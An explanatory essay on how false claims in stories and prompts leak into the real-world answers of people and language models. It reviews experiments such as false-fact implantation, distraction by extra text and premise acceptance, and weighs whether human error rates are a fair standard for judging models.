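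Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the prompt before it. With 10,000 facts, the belief rate on simple questions rose to 86 per cent, even for facts not used in training. A version trained on about a thousand facts stuck to the false fact after both contradictions in 47 per cent of conversations. These higher figures show what deliberate training can do, but they are weak evidence about an ordinary model given a novel.

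They also counted how many of the ten words that the model's internal activity most strongly pointed towards were words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, the average count was 0.53 just after it had read a false fact and 0.007 after a true one. After training, the counts were almost equal, at 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. The original model therefore seems to have registered the falsehood even when it went along with it. However, the count depends on which words they chose to include, and it can't prove what the model would treat as true elsewhere.

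Sutradhar and Roger tested whether training had damaged the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones by having it continue sentences such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". They measured how likely the next word was to be "real" rather than "fictional". Reality separation is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and ones the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River.

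| Model | Famous fiction | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Trained on many false facts, each given in the prompt | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 |

The 0.620 is the average for 25 models, each trained on a different falsehood. They still identified real things as real (0.963), but the probability they gave to made-up things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Training on confidently worded documents about a single falsehood thus made models more likely to treat other made-up things as real.

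The original model's score of 0.992 shows that it can distinguish invented things like Hogwarts from real ones like Eton. But the test prompts contained no stories or false facts, so the score doesn't show whether the model can still do this when a prompt includes them. The test also covered only whether things exist. A model could correctly classify Hogwarts as invented and still treat a false claim about the Atlantic in a Harry Potter book as true.

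### Does any extra text do the same?

A model may answer wrongly after a false sentence because of what the sentence says or just because there is extra text. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the model's raw score for "Berlin" changed.

| Text placed before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
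|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a fall of 2.6 would divide the odds of "Berlin" by about 13, and a fall of 2.3 would divide them by about 10. In this example, an irrelevant sentence about computers lowered the score of the right answer nearly as much as a false sentence about Germany did. Measuring leakage therefore also requires a score for "Munich" and a comparison with harmless text of similar length. In experiments on people, the neutral frame provides that comparison.

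Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the interference to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another. These heads attended to irrelevant text, then promoted words related to it and gave less support to the right answer. Stopping about ten of them, or 1 per cent of a model's heads, from attending to the preceding text recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. It also preserved most of the benefit from helpful text.

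Other experiments also found that true or harmless context can lower accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4 to 22.4 per cent. But accuracy also fell after true statements, and even after the model's own earlier answer, so the model accepting the false claim cannot explain all of the 57-point drop.

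In both experiments, the researchers scored answers against the real world but didn't specify in the prompts which world they meant. Kukreja and colleagues used models that hadn't been trained as chat assistants and only continue a text. A text that has just named Munich as Germany's capital might well do so again, so "Munich" would be a reasonable continuation even though it is factually wrong.

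In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a hundred statements about things that don't exist, then asked whether a true statement was correct. In one condition the statements were about famous fictional places, such as SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom, and in another they were about made-up places, such as Norminsk. After reading about the famous places, the typical model stopped accepting 27 per cent of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted. After reading about the made-up places, it stopped accepting 51 to 53 per cent.

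Familiar fiction was thus less disruptive than unfamiliar fiction. In both cases, the models abandoned true claims about other places but didn't have to adopt any claim from the prompt, so neither result is leakage in the usual sense. Answering "neither true nor false" also counted as abandoning a true claim, and a model might choose that answer more often after reading a hundred statements for which it is correct.

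### Questions about a supposed world

Users often want a model to follow the prompt. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added an unsupported premise to arithmetic problems. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that it couldn't work out Jones's total in dollars. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

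Across four models, responses were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to call the question unanswerable when the added premise was usable. Madiraju accepts that this can be legitimate conditional reasoning, since "given that" introduces the price as a supposition. On a different set of questions, responses sometimes attributed the invented premise to the source passage. This is an error even if the premise is only being supposed, because it misreports where the claim came from.

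Models can also fail by using real-world knowledge when the task excludes it. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt states that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. When asked who lives in Russia, Mistral-7B answered that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name.

This kind of error seems uncommon when the task is simple. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names or dates swapped, and some contained fictional ones. The models only had to reproduce the input faithfully. On a 1-to-5 scale, swapped facts lowered the average faithfulness score by 0.049 and fictional facts lowered it by 0.030.

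In one of the rare lapses, a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. Although 1620 is the true date, it was a mistake here because it didn't match the list.

### People and models on the same task

No published study appears to have given language models the stories from the human experiments, such as "Ocean Voyage" or "The Kidnapping", followed by the same questions, though models have been compared with people on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) gave people and GPT-3, an early large model, stories about a character who may not know that an object has moved. People were right 82.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3 about 74.5 per cent. But the right answer depended on what the character knew, so the test did not measure whether claims in a story affect answers about the real world.

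*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) came closer to a test of leakage. It gave models fictitious texts containing false claims, such as that water is toxic, and scored their answers against the truth. An answer counted as correct if it pointed out the error or asked for more information. The models were not given the short stories that human subjects had read, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

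A direct comparison of people and models would use misleading, accurate and neutral versions of the same story, and tell both groups that the questions are about the real world. It would not show whether the human results are a fair standard for the models.

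## Is human leakage a fair baseline for judging language models?

Suppose a model names the Atlantic as the world's largest ocean in 37 of every 100 attempts when its prompt includes the ocean story, and in 5 of every 100 when it includes the neutral version. Students in the narrator experiment repeated the stories' errors about 37% of the time. If the two tests were alike, the figures support the conclusion that the model makes this kind of mistake no more often than a person does. They are no evidence about whether it does so for the same reason, and they don't settle whether the mistake is acceptable.

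### Describing, explaining and excusing

People can use a human baseline to describe a model's leakage, by showing whether the rate is higher or lower than people's. They can also use it to help explain the leakage, if people and models leak for the same reason, or to excuse it, on the grounds that people do it too.

Equal rates of leakage can have different causes. A student who writes "the Atlantic" after putting the story away has to remember it, whereas a model with the story in its prompt may only be continuing a pattern in the text. The causes may also differ when people and models react to an experiment in the same direction. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one task, participants see a series of letters and say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some non-matching letters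 are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. People and models both accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters, but the models also accepted 32.8 per cent of the ordinary non-matching letters, while people accepted 7.1 per cent.

Leakage is measured as a difference between conditions, so finding that misleading sentences produce extra errors in both people and models is weak evidence that those errors have the same cause.

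A shared cause wouldn't excuse the errors either. A spelling checker that learned from its users' emails might make mistakes for the same reason its users do, and it would still be a poor spelling checker. A different cause doesn't count against a system, just as people accept pocket calculators even though a calculator works nothing like a person doing sums.

The best defence of people who repeat a story's errors is that trusting a novel's incidental facts usually works and that checking them would spoil the book. This defence depends on the reader's circumstances, and it would hold even if few readers repeated such errors. It applies to a model only where the model's circumstances are the same, and a model loses no pleasure by checking a sentence about oceans against what it learned in training.

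### The case for comparing them

The general-knowledge quiz transfers to language models more easily than most psychological tests. A researcher can ask a person and a model "Which is the world's largest ocean?" in the same words and mark their answers in the same way. Hou and colleagues had to adapt other tests for models, replacing coloured ink with colour labels in one task and dropping the time limits in others.

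The neutral frame can be used with a model too. It controls for ignorance, as it does with a student, and also for the errors that any extra text can cause.

Experiments on readers also show that sensible people do not always keep a story separate from the facts, so the same failure in a model does not show that it is unlike a mind. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", the tendency to score nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Researchers can avoid this bias by testing people instead of assuming how they would perform.

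*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) shows why it is worth testing people as well as models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but some instructions asked for a different task, such as judging grammar, and others were irrelevant. People given instructions for a different task tended to do that task, as earlier researchers had assumed, but most of the models behaved very differently. Given irrelevant instructions, however, people behaved much like the models and went on judging whether the sentences followed. Without the human results, researchers could easily have mistaken this behavior for a peculiarity of models.

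### The case against the usual comparison

Most human readers no longer had the story in front of them when they took the quiz, but a model usually does. Hou and colleagues' results on learning a list of 16 words show how much this can matter. People recalled 7.2 words on average after the first presentation and about one and a half more with each repetition. The models recalled 13.5 words the first time and did not improve. Their scores did not measure learning, because the list was still in their context and the "delays" in the test were only labels.

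Having the story available while answering could raise or lower a model's leakage. People with poor memories pick up fewer of a story's errors, which suggests that a model with perfect access to the text could repeat more of them. But the model also has access to the heading that marks the text as fiction, which a human reader might have forgotten or not thought about.

People and models also differ in how they treat sources. Readers often say they knew a story's false "fact" all along, whereas the unmodified model that Sutradhar and Roger tested usually named the prompt as its source. Part of this difference may come from the quiz format, because a student filling in a blank has nowhere to write "according to the story".

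The choice of questions is another problem, because experimenters picked ones that only some students can answer, and a model may answer them all correctly. Gemma 3, for example, started at 99 per cent on Lampinen and colleagues' general questions. In the narrator experiment, students' misinformation answers rose by 31.9 points, and less than a third of that rise replaced right answers. If a model that started with 99 per cent right answers showed the same rise, at least 30.9 points of it would have to replace right answers. The students would mostly have filled gaps in their knowledge, while the model would have contradicted answers it had previously got right.

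The model's training text may also include the old stories used in the test and many articles about them. A model that recognised the ocean sentence as a famous trick might avoid the error without being any better at reading novels. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their own tasks but did not check for it.

Finally, the human rate varies between groups. Most of the figures come from undergraduates, and among Salovich and colleagues' three groups of adults, the added error ranged from 6 to 16 percentage points. A model with an added error of 10 points would be worse than one group and better than another. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, address the need to measure the people in a comparison as carefully as the machine.

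### The rule of matching conditions

These objections show that the published human figures are a poor baseline, but researchers could collect better ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a system's test performance can understate its abilities because of unrelated obstacles. For example, babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. In experiments that only require them to watch, they look longer at objects that float, which suggests they expect objects to fall.

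Firestone suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one of his examples, image-recognition software labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the software had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When experimenters restricted people to labels from that list, people agreed with the software more often than chance would predict.

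Language tests can also mislead when people and models take them under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, they did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that a high score doesn't prove ability either, if the system could have reached it by a shortcut.

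A difference between people and machines is much more informative if it remains after their tests have been carefully matched. Firestone gives the example of software that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, and no difference in the test seemed to explain the software's failure.

### A matched test

To apply this rule to leakage, researchers would first write new stories and keep them off the internet until the test ended. Each story would have a realistic version and a fantastic one, both headed "fiction" and containing the same sentences about the real world. Some readers would read about a sailor who talks about oceans in a harbour café, and others about a sailor who says the same things to a dragon.

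Half of the facts would be known and half new. To identify the known facts, the researchers would question each person two weeks beforehand and each model in a separate conversation, then analyse only those that the person or model had answered correctly. The known facts could therefore differ between participants. This is an example of adapting the task, since the comparison requires only that each participant knows the answers. The new facts would be ones no participant could already know, such as the number of steps in a real village's church tower, which the researchers had counted but not published.

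Every fact would appear in all three frames, rotated across participants. A character might climb "the 143 steps" of the tower (accurate), "the 127 steps" (misleading) or just "the steps" (neutral).

The people would form two groups. An open-book group would keep the story during the quiz, as a model does. A closed-book group would hand it back and take the quiz a day later. Comparing them would show how much of ordinary human leakage depends on memory, which nobody can work out from the existing experiments.

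A closed-book test is harder to arrange for a model. Deleting the story from the prompt leaves the model with nothing to remember, and adding the words "a day has passed" doesn't create a delay. The nearest equivalent is to train a model on the stories and then question it without them. The models in *Believe It or Not* seem rather human in one respect, because they absorbed claims from documents labelled as false even though they easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when researchers asked about them directly. However, Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents to implant each false fact in their comparison models, whereas a reader meets the sentence about the ocean once. This part of the test would be exploratory, and the main comparison would be between the model with the story in its prompt and the open-book group.

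People and models would get the same instructions: the story is fiction, the questions are about the real world, and you should leave a question blank if you don't know the answer. After each answer, they would say where they got it. At the end, they would answer questions about the story, such as which ocean the sailor called the largest. A participant who answers "the Pacific" to the real-world question and "the Atlantic" to the story question has understood both. Someone who answers "the Atlantic" to both may have misread the instructions, so the researchers should also ask participants what they thought the real-world questions were about.

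Small differences in wording or layout between what people and models are shown could make the comparison unfair. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by storing each experiment in one file, from which its software produces both the web page that people see and the prompt that a model receives. A researcher then checks the result against the original experiment.

The researchers would need to test adults of various ages and a range of models. Asking one model the same question a hundred times can't replace asking a hundred people, because Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers vary very little. A small model also can't stand in for a large one, because in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, role-play conversations changed the internal measure of truth most in the largest version of Gemma 3 and hardly at all in the smallest.

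It would also help to ask again, later in the quiz, each question that a participant got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) did this with 49 people to check whether they were guessing, then had them justify their answers. A person or model that switches from "the Atlantic" to "the Pacific" on the second attempt had the right information but failed to use it the first time, whereas one that repeats the error and defends it has a more persistent problem.

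### What the results would mean

The table shows three possible results for known facts, with invented leakage figures in percentage points.

| People, closed book | People, open book | Model, story in prompt | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 30 | A distinctive machine failure |
| 30 | 26 | 27 | Perhaps a shared cause |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | The model does as well as people in the same position |

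In the top row, the model exactly matches the usual human figure, which comes from closed-book readers, so a comparison with them alone would make it look human-like. But people avoid the error when they have the story in front of them and know that the question is about the real world. The model still makes the error under those conditions, so the match can't come from a shared lapse of memory. In the bottom row, the model does far better than closed-book readers but only as well as open-book readers, so a comparison with the closed-book group alone would make it look better than people.

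The middle row would justify looking further. If the cause is shared, fantastic settings should reduce leakage by about the same proportion in people and models, and the same facts should leak most in both. Researchers can test the second prediction by measuring how well the model's rate for each fact predicts people's. They would compare this with how well one half of the people predicts the other half, because even a perfect model of human readers could not be expected to do better. On the text experiments in *CogGym*, the two halves of the human sample agreed at 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best models reached only 0.59. None of those experiments was about leakage, but they show that a model's answers can resemble people's and still be far from matching them.

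Researchers should write down these predictions before seeing any results. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers sharpen their hypotheses about which aspects of human behaviour a model is supposed to capture.

Someone who has no idea how many steps the tower has, and writes 127 because a realistic novel gave that number, is behaving sensibly. High leakage of new facts in both people and models would therefore be no cause for alarm, particularly if they named the story as their source. Finding that the model leaked new facts but not known ones would be more informative, since people leak both. Such a model would be using fiction only to fill gaps in its knowledge, which is better than what people do.

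Other results would point to a failure specific to models even if the overall rates for people and models matched. People hardly ever come to believe that a story's hero exists or that the Pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*, so a model that carried such claims into its answers would be making an error that people rarely make. If the model also gave fewer correct answers after the neutral frame, the cause would be the extra text rather than leakage from the story.

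Even if people and models matched closely on every measure, that would not prove that their errors had the same cause. Models learn from text that people wrote, so if people often confuse the Atlantic with the Pacific in print, a model could reproduce the pattern of errors by a different process. To test this, researchers would have to manipulate the suspected cause. If people and models both repeat the most available answer without checking it, correcting the story's errors as they read should help both, while a general warning should help neither.

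### Which standard should apply?

None of this decides how much leakage is acceptable, and the literature on fair comparison does not address that question. Firestone separates whether machines are similar to people from the engineering goal of making them so, and Millière and Rathkopf say they are not debating whether models should be human-like.

The best argument for using the human rate is that a reader who can't ask the model will rely on memory or ask a friend, and the same novel may have misled them both. If their memory leaks at 30 points and the model at 5, rejecting the model because 5 is too many leaves the reader worse off. A stricter standard also has drawbacks. Adults who distrust fantasies miss true facts in them, and a model trained to distrust stories might do the same. It might also correct a novelist who only wanted help with an invented world.

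The best argument for a stricter standard is that a language model consulted by very many people is more like an encyclopaedia than an undergraduate taking a quiz. No publisher would defend an entry that called the Atlantic the largest ocean by pointing out that students make the same mistake. Checking every remark in a novel isn't worth one reader's time, but a developer who fixes an error fixes it for every user, so far more checking can be worthwhile.

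The number of users doesn't justify a stricter standard by itself. A million people who relied on their own memories would make as many mistakes as a million who relied on a model with the same error rate. The difference is that the model's mistakes can all be the same mistake. Suppose that each of three friends has a 10 per cent chance of naming the Atlantic, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them do so is

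3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent, so asking around is a good way to catch the error. If all three got their answer from one model that tells everybody the same thing, the chance is still 10 per cent and asking around achieves nothing. Real friends are less independent than this, since they may have read the same novel, but they are seldom as alike as three copies of one answer.

This argument is strongest for false claims that a model absorbed in training, because those can reach every user. A false claim in a story that one person pastes into a prompt normally affects only that conversation. The reason to be strict in that case is that the error should be easy to avoid, because the story is labeled as fiction, the question is about the real world, and the model could answer it correctly before the story was added.

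Users also can't count on a model to sound unsure when it is wrong. On a set of two-choice knowledge questions, Hou and colleagues' models were right 65.9 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 85.9 per cent, while people were right 72.2 per cent of the time with a confidence of 79.3. (Only 21 of the 54 models were both less accurate and more confident than people, and the study included no closed commercial models.)

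For well-known facts, the stricter standard is more justified, and the human rate mainly helps someone decide whether to trust the model or their own memory. When the model has no source but the fiction, a low rate of repetition is the wrong goal. The answer "127 steps, according to the novel" repeats a false claim, but it also shows the user what to check.
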